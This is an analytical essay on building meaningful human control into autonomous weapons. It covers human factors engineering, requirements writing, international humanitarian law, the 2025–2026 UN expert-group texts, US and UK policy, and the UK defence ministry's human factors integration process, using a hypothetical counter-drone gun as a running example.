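# Designing human control into autonomous weapons: human factors and requirements engineering

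## What it means to design human control into a weapon

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Some, such as the guns on warships that shoot down incoming missiles, have been in service for decades. Few people defend weapons that apply force without any human control, but people agree much less about what control requires. It is partly an engineering problem, because what a person can do about a weapon in the moment depends on how much warning it gives, what it displays and which commands it accepts. Designers decide most of this long before anyone uses the weapon.

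Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law writing for the Modern War Institute, describes a hypothetical strike. An armed drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote area, and its software predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. The operators receive an alert and a request to authorise a strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still deciding whether to approve the request. With one second left, the drone fires, and six noncombatants die.

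The operator could have stopped this strike by rejecting it. But fifteen seconds left little time to find out who might be hurt, and the software treated silence as permission. The operator chose neither the deadline nor the default. If the designers had chosen the opposite default, the same operator, equally hesitant and poorly informed, would have let the vehicle go. Trabucco concludes that it is a mistake to ask only whether the operator had control, and that we should also consider the developers and the planner who authorized the drone to strike in remote areas.

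### Real and nominal control

"Meaningful human control" is the demand that people keep real, not just nominal, control over the use of force. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by a British NGO, brought the phrase into the debate. Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), derive the demand from two premises. The first is that a machine applying force without any human control is broadly unacceptable. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not exercise substantive control. The second premise is harder for engineers to address, because it is easier to add a button than to ensure that the person pressing it understands the situation.

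Under nominal control, a human is present in the process but lacks the time, understanding or means to affect the outcome. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, note that such a person may be there mainly to satisfy a policy, and may also serve as a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame for a result they could not have changed. Trabucco's operator is close to that position.

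It is also unclear what people are supposed to control. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, lists several readings: control over the weapon, over its critical functions (selecting and engaging targets), or over individual attacks. Article 36 meant individual attacks. The choice affects design because a master switch may be enough for control over the weapon, whereas control over each attack requires somebody to have information about that attack.

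### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of military autonomy often sort systems by the human's place in a control loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, the weapon operates by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. Engineers call this supervisory control. With a human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation.

These labels record where a person sits, and they leave out whether the person can do anything useful there. Trabucco's drone sent a request for authorisation, which sounds like a human in the loop, and then fired without an answer. A five-level scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey does separate the two behaviours. Umbrello (2021), in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, reproduces it:

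| Level | What the human does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Selects the target and initiates the attack |
| 2 | Chooses among targets that the program suggests |
| 3 | Must approve the program's target before the attack |
| 4 | Has a restricted time to veto the program's target |
| 5 | Nothing; the program selects and attacks |

The drone appeared to be level 3 on this scale but operated at level 4. Level 4 applies whether the operator has two seconds or two minutes to veto, and whether they have a clear picture or only a symbol on a map.

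Ordinary air strikes raise the same difficulty, even without autonomous weapons. Umbrello uses an example from the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, in which a pilot flies through cloud and heavy rain at night to drop GPS-guided bombs on a military compound. Planners have already chosen the target and munitions and estimated the harm to civilians. The pilot flies to the release area, the onboard computer suggests when to release the bombs, and the pilot authorises the release. The pilot is in the loop, but cannot see the compound and has almost no independent basis for judging the attack, so Umbrello does not count this as sufficiently meaningful control. If anyone has such control, it is the organisation that planned the mission.

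The labels can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose a commander activates a weapon for ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea, against one kind of target. Nobody supervises it, yet the commander may have a better idea of what it will do than Trabucco's operator had. This is prior control, in which people limit the targets, area, duration or permitted actions before activation. Boardman and McNeish point out that it may be the only feasible kind when an enemy jams communications, when a close-in defence has to react faster than people can, or when systems outnumber the people available to watch them. But whoever sets the limits has to foresee the legal and moral contingencies that a supervisor would otherwise deal with as they came up.

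Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air defence systems and examined several notorious failures. They concluded that decades of automation had gradually diminished meaningful control in specific situations, even though a human operator remained. An operator's presence is therefore weak evidence of control. Their data are qualitative and they chose the failures for their prominence, so their study can't be used to estimate how often control fails.

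### Two traditions and a shared vocabulary

The engineering tradition is the older one. Anthony and Boardman begin its history with a 1971 guide for designers of naval equipment in *Human Factors Integration (HFI)*, a briefing by the British defence ministry's own team. A standard for all three services followed in 1983. In the mid-1980s the US Army created MANPRINT, short for manpower and personnel integration, which brought crew numbers, selection and training into design alongside the equipment. The British Army adopted it later in the decade, and the ministry extended it to all three services under the name human factors integration (HFI). The American term is now human systems integration. Anthony and Boardman define HFI as a systematic process for identifying, tracking and resolving human-related issues. They list project cost, project risk and the practicalities of contracting as its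 drivers, but not the law of armed conflict.

The other tradition began as an argument with the same ministry. British ministers had told Parliament that weapons would always be under human control, but a 2011 doctrine note said it was "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and that this would be legal if the system properly assessed the relevant principles. Article 36 replied in April 2013 that "human control" needed a more specific meaning, and proposed three requirements for each attack. The operator and planners must have adequate information about the target area, why the system suggested an object as a target, the mission's objectives and the weapon's effects. A human must initiate the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The phrase soon entered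 the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

Trabucco objects to all three. She argues that the law already requires the information, that a positive action sacrifices the speed for which armed forces want autonomy, and that accountability comes too late to affect what the weapon does. The objection about speed has merit and may be decisive for some defensive weapons. The objection about information is weaker from a designer's standpoint. The law can require a commander to know why a system marked an object as hostile, but the commander will not know unless someone built the system to provide the reason. On accountability, Roff and Moyes had already argued that people who expect to face consequences act differently beforehand.

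Engineers use a few terms in a strict sense when they turn such demands into a product. A system's life cycle runs from first idea to scrapping; the British ministry divides it into concept, assessment, demonstration, manufacture, in-service and disposal. A system requirement is a testable statement of what the system must do or of a limit it must stay within. "The system shall be easy to use" is not a proper requirement because no test could show whether the system meets it. For a hypothetical gun that defends a base against small drones, a testable requirement might be that a trained operator can cancel an engagement within four seconds of the alert, at night, with three drones on the display. Verification checks that the finished gun meets this requirement, for instance by timing operators. Validation checks that the gun meets its users' needs in real use. The gun could pass verification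 but fail validation if operators cancel within three seconds without knowing which of the three objects to spare.

### Why control has to start early

That operator's control depends on more than the display. The distance at which the radar detects the incoming drone and the drone's speed determine how much time the software, the crew and the gun have to share before impact. A better display can reduce how much of that time is wasted but cannot extend it. If the operator sits far from the gun and the data link drops, a command to stop will not arrive. If the classification software discards the camera image and passes on only a label and a score, no later display can show the operator the image. If the base has posts for only one operator per shift, nobody will have been recruited or trained to give a second opinion.

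In Trabucco's strike, programmers could have reversed the system's default response to silence late in development. But extending the fifteen seconds to a minute at that stage would have required a sensor or source of intelligence that found the vehicle sooner.

*Human-System Integration in the System Development Process* (2007), by an expert committee of the US National Research Council, concludes that many systems failed because developers considered the human role only once design problems had appeared. The committee says that early attention to that role can change performance by orders of magnitude, while waiting until test and evaluation brings improvements of a few per cent at best. It offers no measured comparison, so these conclusions should carry only the weight of experienced judgement. Anthony and Boardman describe how the delay comes about. Users get involved too late, understanding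 of the requirements peaks when there is no scope left for change, and suppliers grow less willing to hear from users because they fear delay and expense.

Umbrello makes a philosophical argument for starting early. He distinguishes an operational level of control, which covers military planning and targeting, from a design level, for which he draws on the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. Their account sets two conditions. The tracking condition requires that the system respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand its capabilities and effects, and to understand that others may have legitimate moral reactions to that person's part in them. Umbrello claims that control over design is "more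 stringent" than direct operational control because being in the loop is not enough to count as having control. For example, a commander with a kill switch and a live status display may still not understand why the weapon acts as it does.

"Stringent" here means that the test is harder to pass, not that designers have more control over events than operators do. One part of the account is quite permissive. If the commander does not understand the weapon but its programmers do, and it responds to their reasons, Umbrello holds that the programmers have meaningful human control over it. He says the same of designers, the military institution and even the state. Roff and Moyes reject this substitution. They treat design and development as the first layer of control, but they insist on human legal judgement at the tactical level for each attack and deny that a person higher up can stand in for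 it. Umbrello concedes that planning may be insufficient for weapons, especially those on the ground, that meet changing situations after launch. These objections do not affect his point about the kill switch, which is the part of his account an engineer can use.

### What late changes cost, and what early requirements miss

Advocates of early human factors work often cite a number for its savings. The FAA, the American civil aviation regulator, repeats a rule of thumb, which it credits to a 1988 work by Gilb, that each dollar spent early saves a hundred once the system is released. The National Academies' *Lessons from the Workshop* argues the same point, "pay now or pay later," from examples. The National Academies acknowledged in its conclusion to that workshop that people can quantify costs and benefits fairly well in only a few cases.

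The claim that software issues take more effort to fix the later they are addressed has weak support. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced nearly every citation for it back to Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* and related works, which used data from large systems of the 1970s. One later paper listed nine sources for the effect, but only Boehm's was based on real project data. Menzies and colleagues also analysed 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that fixing an issue in a later phase did not take consistently or substantially more effort.

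That result does not transfer directly to weapons. Most of the projects were small, only two were embedded systems, and the analysis stopped at delivery. All used a development method with frequent reviews, which came from the employer of two of the authors. Large projects may differ. Menzies and colleagues cite ratios above 1 to 100 from IBM and Toshiba, though without raw data to check them against. They also cite a million-line missile defence system on which the cost of fixes rose only slowly through implementation and testing. Boehm attributed that success to a process that removed architectural risk early, so the example is evidence against a steep cost curve but supports early work on architecture.

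None of these figures measures the cost of a late human factors change to a weapon, so a programme should not use the hundredfold ratio to justify its budget. The case for starting early has to be based on the physical limits: radar range, data links, what data the computers store, and how many people are on shift.

Early requirements, however, are partly guesses about how a system will be used. The National Research Council committee insisted on an early start but considered it "equally risky" to define human requirements before anyone fully understands them. It observed that nobody knows all the modes and interface states of a complex system at the outset. Designers of the hypothetical gun might assume that the operator watches the screen. In a trial with a rough prototype, they might find that alerts tend to come while the operator is on the radio, which a careful analysis on paper could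 easily miss. The committee recommended developing systems in increments, with requirements stated first as broad capabilities and in more detail later.

Incremental development suits software better than radar, because a radar bought in the first increment still determines the warning time in the third. Decisions that are hard to reverse, such as those about detection range, links, stored data and crew posts, therefore need to be made early, with some margin for error. Alert wording and screen layout can wait for trials. Some trials should still take place before the radar is chosen, because testing a mock-up with real operators can replace guesses about how they will use the system.

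## What law and policy require of human control

The law of armed conflict and government policy constrain a weapons programme before it has chosen a radar or recruited an operator for a trial. Together they determine which judgements people have to make about an attack, and so what those people need to know and by when. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes procurement as the phase in which states conduct legal reviews and specify how people and machines interact. The description comes from its notice for a briefing that UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists among the events at its March 2026 talks. A lawyer who first sees the weapon at the end of procurement can reject it or restrict its use, but it is too late to ask for a different sensor.

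The law is hard to translate into engineering requirements because it regulates decisions and contains little about equipment. No treaty specifies how much time an operator must have or what a display must show.

### Who has to judge what, and when

For most states, the main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) summarises these rules as requiring attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians, avoid causing civilians disproportionate harm, and do what is feasible to protect them. These rules of international humanitarian law (IHL) bind states and people, so someone is still responsible for judging whether an attack is lawful when software has identified the target.

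Distinction requires an attacker to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. The protocol puts the duty to verify the target on those who plan or decide upon an attack. A soldier with a rifle may make that judgement seconds before firing. But A News points out that the user of an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. The user must therefore judge whether anything that matches a target profile, in a given area and period, is a military objective.

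Such a judgement can be right when the user makes it but wrong by the time the weapon fires. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian service. The bus was a military objective only because of its use. A tank or a warship is one by nature, so a target profile for tanks is less likely to go out of date. The example gun defends a base against small drones, and a quadcopter carrying a grenade may look the same on radar as one carrying a news camera.

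Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Whoever decides on the attack must make this comparison beforehand. Software can estimate where fragments will fall, but the advantage depends on the commander's plan, which may change within hours. Most of the harm from the gun would come from rounds that miss and from drones that fall with their explosives on board, so the commander needs to know where both would land for every direction in which the gun may fire. The expected harm also depends on the time of day if there is a market beyond the eastern fence.

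It is also unclear what counts as one attack when a commander activates the gun once and it engages six drones in ten minutes. If the activation counts as the attack, the commander must weigh all six engagements before seeing any of the drones.

The rules on precautions come closest to describing an operator's job. Planners must do everything feasible to verify targets and must choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm. They must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. An attack must be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The protocol does not specify who must do this, so in practice the duty falls on whoever knows of the problem and can stop the attack.

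If nobody watches the gun after activation, the duty to cancel may never arise, because no reason to cancel will become apparent to anyone. The duties to verify and to choose suitable means still apply, however, and a commander who picks an unsupervised weapon when a supervised one was available must answer for that choice. Design also affects which checks are feasible. An operator who never receives the camera image cannot feasibly check it, and that limit was set by a designer, perhaps ten years earlier.

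The law affects that designer's work most directly through the legal review. Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The state makes this judgement, usually through military lawyers who depend on engineers for evidence. The review covers the weapon and its expected uses, so a favourable result does not make any later attack lawful. A reviewer might accept the gun for an airfield in open country but exclude its use in a town. That exclusion must then be written into the software, the manual or the commander's orders.

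Not every state has these duties in the same form. The United States and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, although the United States reviews new weapons under its own policy. An engineer therefore needs to ask a national legal adviser which rules bind the customer, and the answer may change if the customer exports the weapon.

### The UN draft, clause by clause

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. From 2024, a group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its chair revised as positions changed. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December 2025, is the most detailed statement of what many of these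 states hoped to ask of designers. Nothing in the draft was final until the group had agreed on everything.

The draft prohibited the use of a lethal autonomous weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as international humanitarian law requires. It then called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures that states should take to ensure it. "Should" is weaker than the wording of the prohibition, and some of the measures would constrain a design much more than others.

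The most practical of them asked states to make effects predictable and controllable by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake by itself. This is prior control. Limiting the duration, for example, reduces the expected number of mistaken engagements. Suppose one civilian drone strays into the example gun's sector every 50 hours on average, and the software mistakes 5% of them for hostile ones. If the commander activates the gun for ten minutes, the expected number of civilian drones is 1/300, and the expected number of mistaken engagements is 1/6,000. If the gun stays active for a 30-day month with the same software, the expected numbers are about 14 and 0.7.

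That calculation assumes that the 5% error rate holds. A cap on the number of engagements helps when the rate is higher, for instance because a software fault makes the gun treat every bird as a drone. With a cap of three, the gun stops after three birds and waits for a person. However, an enemy could use up the cap by sending three cheap decoys first. The draft left states to choose the numbers.

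Under another measure, the system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning while it operates. Mission parameters are the limits and settings that people gave the weapon. Software that lowers its own threshold for calling an object hostile during a heavy raid would plainly be a problem under this clause. A gun that extends its sector by a hundred metres to follow a drone is harder to classify, because the significance of the change may depend on whether the added area is empty field or includes a road. Engineers can avoid some disputes over which changes are significant by listing the parameters that the software may never change.

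The draft asked for timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism by which the weapon destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself. A designer could therefore comply without giving anyone a stop command, for example by building a gun that switches itself off after ten minutes. A timer still works when the enemy jams the data link, but it doesn't help an operator who realises in the second minute that a medical helicopter is approaching. For that operator, "timely" has to cover all the time between noticing the helicopter and the last round leaving the barrel.

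The draft listed understandable human-machine interfaces under responsibility and accountability, along with guidance and training. It presented these interfaces as a way to promote responsibility and reduce the risk of unintended engagements. It didn't specify what the operator should understand, and an operator can know that a red symbol means "hostile" without knowing why the software classified the target as hostile.

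Under a clause separate from bias in data sets, states were to prevent and mitigate automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, "as much as possible". This requirement is unusual in a legal text because the bias arises from the combination of operator, display, workload and past experience with the machine. An order to be sceptical is unlikely to be enough on its own, because most people will stop checking if the weapon is right 99 times in a row, even when the manual requires it.

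The draft required designers as well as users to take all of this into account. Its life-cycle section added legal reviews, including for modifications with a significant impact on targeting functions or effects, and testing with realistic simulations of operational use.

### What survived in September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair, who stopped the clock that evening so delegates could finish overnight. The report, which UNODA lists as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, is not binding. It differs from the December draft in ways that matter to engineers.

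The report kept the main idea. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), it affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts systems that cannot comply. The chair described the report similarly the following week, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the preparatory meeting. He added that the report specifies how people exercise this judgement and control and includes measures to reduce risk at various stages of the life cycle.

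The group also kept the definition but reworked it. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reported that by March states had begun to agree that the definition should include identifying targets as well as selecting and engaging them. On the last evening, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair put on record the group's understanding that the new wording depends on what a system can do, regardless of its intended purpose or primary function. This makes the definition hard to design around. If the example gun has an autonomous mode, the definition appears to cover it even if the crew normally approves every shot.

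The chair also distinguished between a specific group of targets that the personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation, and a category within which the system finds its own targets. An instruction to shoot any small drone in the northern sector specifies a category, so the gun stays within the definition. An operator who designates four drones already on the screen has chosen a specific group.

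At least one control measure was still in the text hours before adoption. Türkiye commented that evening on paragraph 36D, which it read as allowing autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had previously authorised. The paragraph evidently descends from the December clause on parameters, though its wording had changed. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from 3 September, the chair told delegates that he now used "material" throughout because words like "substantially" were ambiguous. "Material" is not obviously clearer to a programmer. Legal reviews were also still in the text that evening, in paragraph 37.

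Other clauses were also dropped. The December draft would have restricted these weapons to "military objects" within a defined perimeter. The ICRC, which describes this as a restriction to military objectives by nature, noted that the July 2026 draft omitted it. On 3 September, the chair removed a paragraph on manufacture and transfer. He explained that some delegations found "shall" too much like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal but continued to support the text.

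The last changes affected engineering most. The July draft had explicitly required predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and the ICRC had asked states to keep that requirement. According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted version does not mention these four properties, design and development, or ethical considerations. Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, so it has a reason to emphasise losses. But Austria, which joined the consensus, also told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

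The December draft would have had states ensure that the people responsible understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations. The chair told delegates on 3 September that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the revised text would instead have states ensure that the weapon "can be understood". His later summary of the adopted report keeps this idea. Poor training of a particular crew could breach the December requirement, but not the revised one, which is met as long as a suitable person could understand the weapon. That is a fair thing to demand from a manufacturer, but it leaves open whether the crew on duty understands the weapon.

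These accounts do not establish the adopted wording on engagement limits, deactivation, interfaces or automation bias. Armenia welcomed safeguards on "reliability and bias" in the draft of 3 September, but the references to reliability were gone two days later. People writing contract clauses therefore can't assume that states agreed to the December draft, and would need to check the final report.

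The deletions matter less to engineers than they might seem to. IHL still requires a commander to anticipate the effects of an attack, which is impossible with a weapon that behaves unpredictably. Article 36 of the protocol still covers study and development. But engineers did lose a sentence, accepted by 128 states, that they could have shown to a project manager who wanted to save money by removing the explanation from the display.

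### Two more years, and the disagreement behind them

The September report went to the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report. The proposal did not get consensus. The conference instead gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to a binding instrument was "still open", A News reported. A weapon programme that starts now will probably have fixed its sensors before the instrument's legal nature is decided.

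Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations in September, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. Reuters put support for binding rules at around 100 countries in November. The ICRC cites a figure of 163, but this comes from a UN General Assembly committee resolution that called for negotiating "an instrument", which need not be binding. Under the consensus rule, none of these majorities can force a decision.

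The ICRC wants more than a restatement of IHL. It proposes to ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, or whose target profile represents people. It finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of violations against wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. It also wants to restore the restriction to military objectives by nature. That restriction is easy to apply to a gun that shoots at missiles, but it may cause trouble for the example gun, because many hostile small drones are adapted commercial models. The ICRC's working paper doesn't address whether such a drone is a military objective by nature or only by use. If it is one only by use, the restriction might exclude one of the less controversial uses of these weapons.

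States that want a treaty also argue that it would make the rules more consistent. Austria told the preparatory meeting that many different national approaches and interpretations risked undermining international law. Engineers have some reason to agree, since a company that sells to several countries would rather design for one standard.

Russia sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. It told the same meeting that IHL applies fully, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that human control is important for ensuring compliance, but that each state should decide what forms and methods of control to use. The United States also prefers national guidelines to binding international rules, and it sought flexibility in the September text on human judgement, according to the Reuters report *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* in The Straits Times. The argument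 for national discretion is that control takes different forms for a torpedo, a missile defence gun and a loitering drone, so a single rule could ban safe weapons or require controls that serve no purpose. However, if each state decides for itself, outsiders have few standards for judging its choice.

Türkiye joined the consensus with a long list of understandings. In its view, the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control in every phase of use. It does not accept the text as a step towards a treaty, or as evidence of customary law that would bind states outside the protocol. It also rejected any reading that would oblige states to share source code or training data. These points are compatible with quite demanding designs, because if IHL already requires commanders to anticipate effects and verify targets,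 a designer who aims only to meet existing law must still give them the means to do so. Türkiye's statement mainly weakens the claim that the UN text adds anything to existing IHL.

### American and British policy

National policy usually affects a defence contractor more directly than the UN text because it can appear in the contract. The American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The 2023 version requires the department to design its weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As a design requirement, this is more useful to an engineer than the adopted UN report, but the directive does not define "appropriate". American officials have explained that the right level differs between weapons, situations and even functions of the same weapon, and that it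 need not mean manual control.

The directive also requires a weapon to complete engagements within a time and area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. In Lena Trabucco's hypothetical strike, the drone treated silence as permission. A rule like this would have pushed the designers to make it treat silence as refusal, at least once the vehicle left the area the commander had in mind. The directive also requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions.

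Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The first review comes early enough to affect the choice of sensors. But the directive exempts some weapons from these reviews, including those that defend staffed bases against sudden or massed attacks while an operator supervises them, provided they do not select people as targets. The example gun would probably qualify. It would not need the senior reviews but would still have to meet the design requirements, so much would depend on whether the operator could really supervise it. The Pentagon can revise the directive without new legislation, so a contract should cite it by date.

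The British defence ministry's 2022 policy on artificial intelligence, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This could mean either supervisory or prior control. "Involvement" is a weaker word than "control", since an operator who approves every suggestion without looking is still involved. The requirement depends mostly on the meaning of "context-appropriate", which Boardman and McNeish, at the ministry's laboratory, have tried to define for particular systems.

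The American and British formulas have the same gap as the UN text. Each makes the amount of control depend on circumstances, and none supplies a threshold. I­t seems unlikely that a better phrase would fix this, because a threshold in seconds that suits a gun would be absurd for a sea mine. A programme has to set its own thresholds, give reasons for them and have somebody with legal authority accept them. For the example gun, the work would start from questions like these, each of which still has to become a testable requirement:

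| Obligation | Who bears it | Design question |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction: attack only military objectives (IHL) | Those who plan, decide on or carry out the attack | What can the sensors show that separates a hostile drone from a civilian one? |
| Proportionality: no excessive expected civilian harm (IHL) | The commander who decides on the attack | Can the commander see where rounds and debris would land, in every permitted direction of fire? |
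| Precautions: verify the target (IHL) | Planners and commanders | Does the camera image reach someone who has time to look at it? |
| Precautions: cancel or suspend (IHL) | Whoever learns of the problem and can act | How long does a stop command take to work, and what happens if the link fails? |
| Legal review (Article 36 of the protocol, or national policy) | The state | Which conditions of use did the review assume, and which software changes reopen it? |
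| Limits on targets, area, duration and engagements (December 2025 UN draft) | The state, through its commanders | Which limits can the commander set, and does the gun enforce them? |
| No significant change of mission parameters without a human (December 2025 UN draft) | The state | Which settings can the software alter, and who has to approve? |
| Measures against automation bias (December 2025 UN draft) | The state | What would lead an operator to disagree with the gun when it is wrong? |
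| Appropriate levels of human judgment (US directive) | The US defence department, and contractors through their contracts | What does the gun do when it cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area? |
| Context-appropriate human involvement (UK policy) | The British defence ministry | Is real-time supervision possible against several drones at once, or must the control come from limits set beforehand? |

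## Making human factors work part of a weapons programme

The operator of the example gun will see a camera image only if somebody asks for one while the sensor contract is still open. That person needs a budget, some authority and the right to attend the meetings where the programme trades one requirement for another. Defence ministries try to provide these through acquisition rules that require programmes to do human factors work and name the people responsible for it.

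The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 912 Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems* (2024), version 3.0, contains the British rules and applies to all defence acquisition projects. It treats human factors integration (HFI) as a management activity and leaves the studies and the design to specialists. The ministry plans to review the publication every two years, but in April 2026 the web page that carries it, *Human Factors Integration in defence systems (JSP 912)* (2014), had last been updated in May 2024.

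### The five domains

The ministry sorts people-related questions into five domains: personnel, training, human factors engineering, system safety and health hazards, and organisational and social. Human factors engineering most obviously affects control over force, because it covers displays, controls and the division of functions between people and machine. But an operator with a good display can still fail for reasons that fall under the other domains. Training affects whether the crew recognises the conditions in which the software tends to be wrong. The organisational and social domain covers ways of working, which would include whether a junior operator may stop the gun without asking permission.

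Personnel is more than an administrative matter, because each seat that must be staffed around the clock requires several posts. If each operator works 42 of the week's 168 hours, keeping one seat at the gun filled takes four people, before any leave or illness. A second seat, for someone to check the camera while the first operator is on the radio, takes four more. A project team that discovers this need during trials may well not get the posts.

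The safety domain is less relevant than it sounds. JSP 912 defines it in terms of death, injury or illness among people who come into contact with the system, principally its operators and maintainers. It is doubtful whether this includes a civilian two kilometres away whose drone the gun mistakes for a hostile one. A team could finish its work on noise, fumes and lifting injuries without considering who might be hurt if the gun fires at the wrong object without malfunctioning.

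### From the first idea to the contract

The British process has six stages and 52 core activities. It starts in the front-line command that wants the weapon. The command appoints an "HFI Focus", who is likely to be a desk officer with other duties and needs only an awareness of the subject. The officer writes a first HFI plan, reviews accident and near-miss records from earlier equipment, identifies who will operate and maintain the new weapon, and contributes to the user requirements document.

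That contribution can be general, but it is necessary because the detailed requirements that come later must trace back to it. If the user requirements for the gun specify only how many drones it should destroy, a later request for a camera feed seems optional. The engineer who asks for the feed can justify it if the user requirements also include the crew being able to tell hostile drones from others.

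The project team that buys the weapon then appoints an HFI Focus of its own, who organises the Early Human Factors Analysis. Every programme must do this analysis, though only "at some level of detail". The ministry recommends workshops where users, trainers, engineers and others go through the domains, ask what could go wrong, and judge how likely and serious each problem is. They record the results in a register of risks, assumptions, issues, dependencies and opportunities, with an owner, a priority, a mitigation strategy and a status for each entry. The analysis also justifies most later spending on human factors, so a problem that nobody raises early may never get funding.

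The assumptions matter more to control over force than they usually seem to. For the gun, the team might record that the radar detects a small drone at three kilometres in rain, that the base provides two operators per shift, and that the lawyers reviewed the gun for open country only. If one of these stops being true, somebody has to notice, because the operator can then do less or the commander is permitted to order less. JSP 912 doesn't oblige a team to record the legal assumptions, and none of its 52 activities is a legal review. A careful team would enter them in the register anyway, because the ministry and the supplier maintain it jointly once there is a contract.

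Defence Standard 00-251 (2021), the companion to JSP 912, contains generic requirements that a team can adapt. User requirements describe what people need in order to contribute to the capability. System requirements describe characteristics of the equipment and its crew. Process requirements commit the supplier to particular human factors work, and a team needs the agreement of the ministry's HFI policy team to depart from them. The system requirements suit every kind of project, so none of them is measurable until the team adapts it to its own weapon. For each one, the team and its stakeholders agree an owner, a minimum and a desired level of performance, a way of demonstrating compliance, and how far they are willing to trade it off.

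Whether a control requirement survives procurement can depend on how it is recorded. Suppose a gun's operator must be able to stop an engagement within four seconds, and a bidder offers a large saving if the ministry accepts six. If the requirement has a medium priority and no stated reason, the ministry will probably accept the offer. The requirement is much harder to bargain away if its entry traces it to the legal duty to cancel an attack and marks it as not tradable without legal advice.

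Bidders must submit an HFI plan and state whether they comply with each human factors requirement. The HFI Focus scores these documents and may commission an independent analysis to check whether the proposed design can achieve what the bidder claims. The UK Ministry of Defence considers such checks particularly important for finished products, which are hard to change but can sometimes be tested before purchase.

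### From the contract to the field

Once the contract is signed, most of the work moves to the supplier, whose HFI manager runs the analyses, builds prototypes for representative users to try, and makes sure that subcontractors do their share. The ministry's HFI Focus usually chairs a joint working group that reviews the results. The Focus also approves the supplier's plan, but this approval covers only how the supplier will work and does not mean that the ministry will accept the weapon.

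Design changes in this phase can reduce human control without anyone intending it. For example, the gun's radar engineers might raise the detection threshold to get rid of false alarms from birds. The change is sensible, but the radar would then report real drones later, leaving the operator with two seconds less. JSP 912 requires the supplier to assess design changes from other engineering fields for effects on the human factors requirements. That only works if the radar engineers know that those two seconds matter.

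Some shortcomings will remain, and the ministry must then pass them on to people who can work around them. JSP 912 gives the example of a system that fits only some body sizes, so the armed forces have to select operators it fits. If the gun's display becomes unreadable with more than five drones on it, the equivalent might be an order limiting autonomous operation during large raids. Such orders are legitimate, but each one gives a tired crew something more to remember and replaces a design that would have made it unnecessary.

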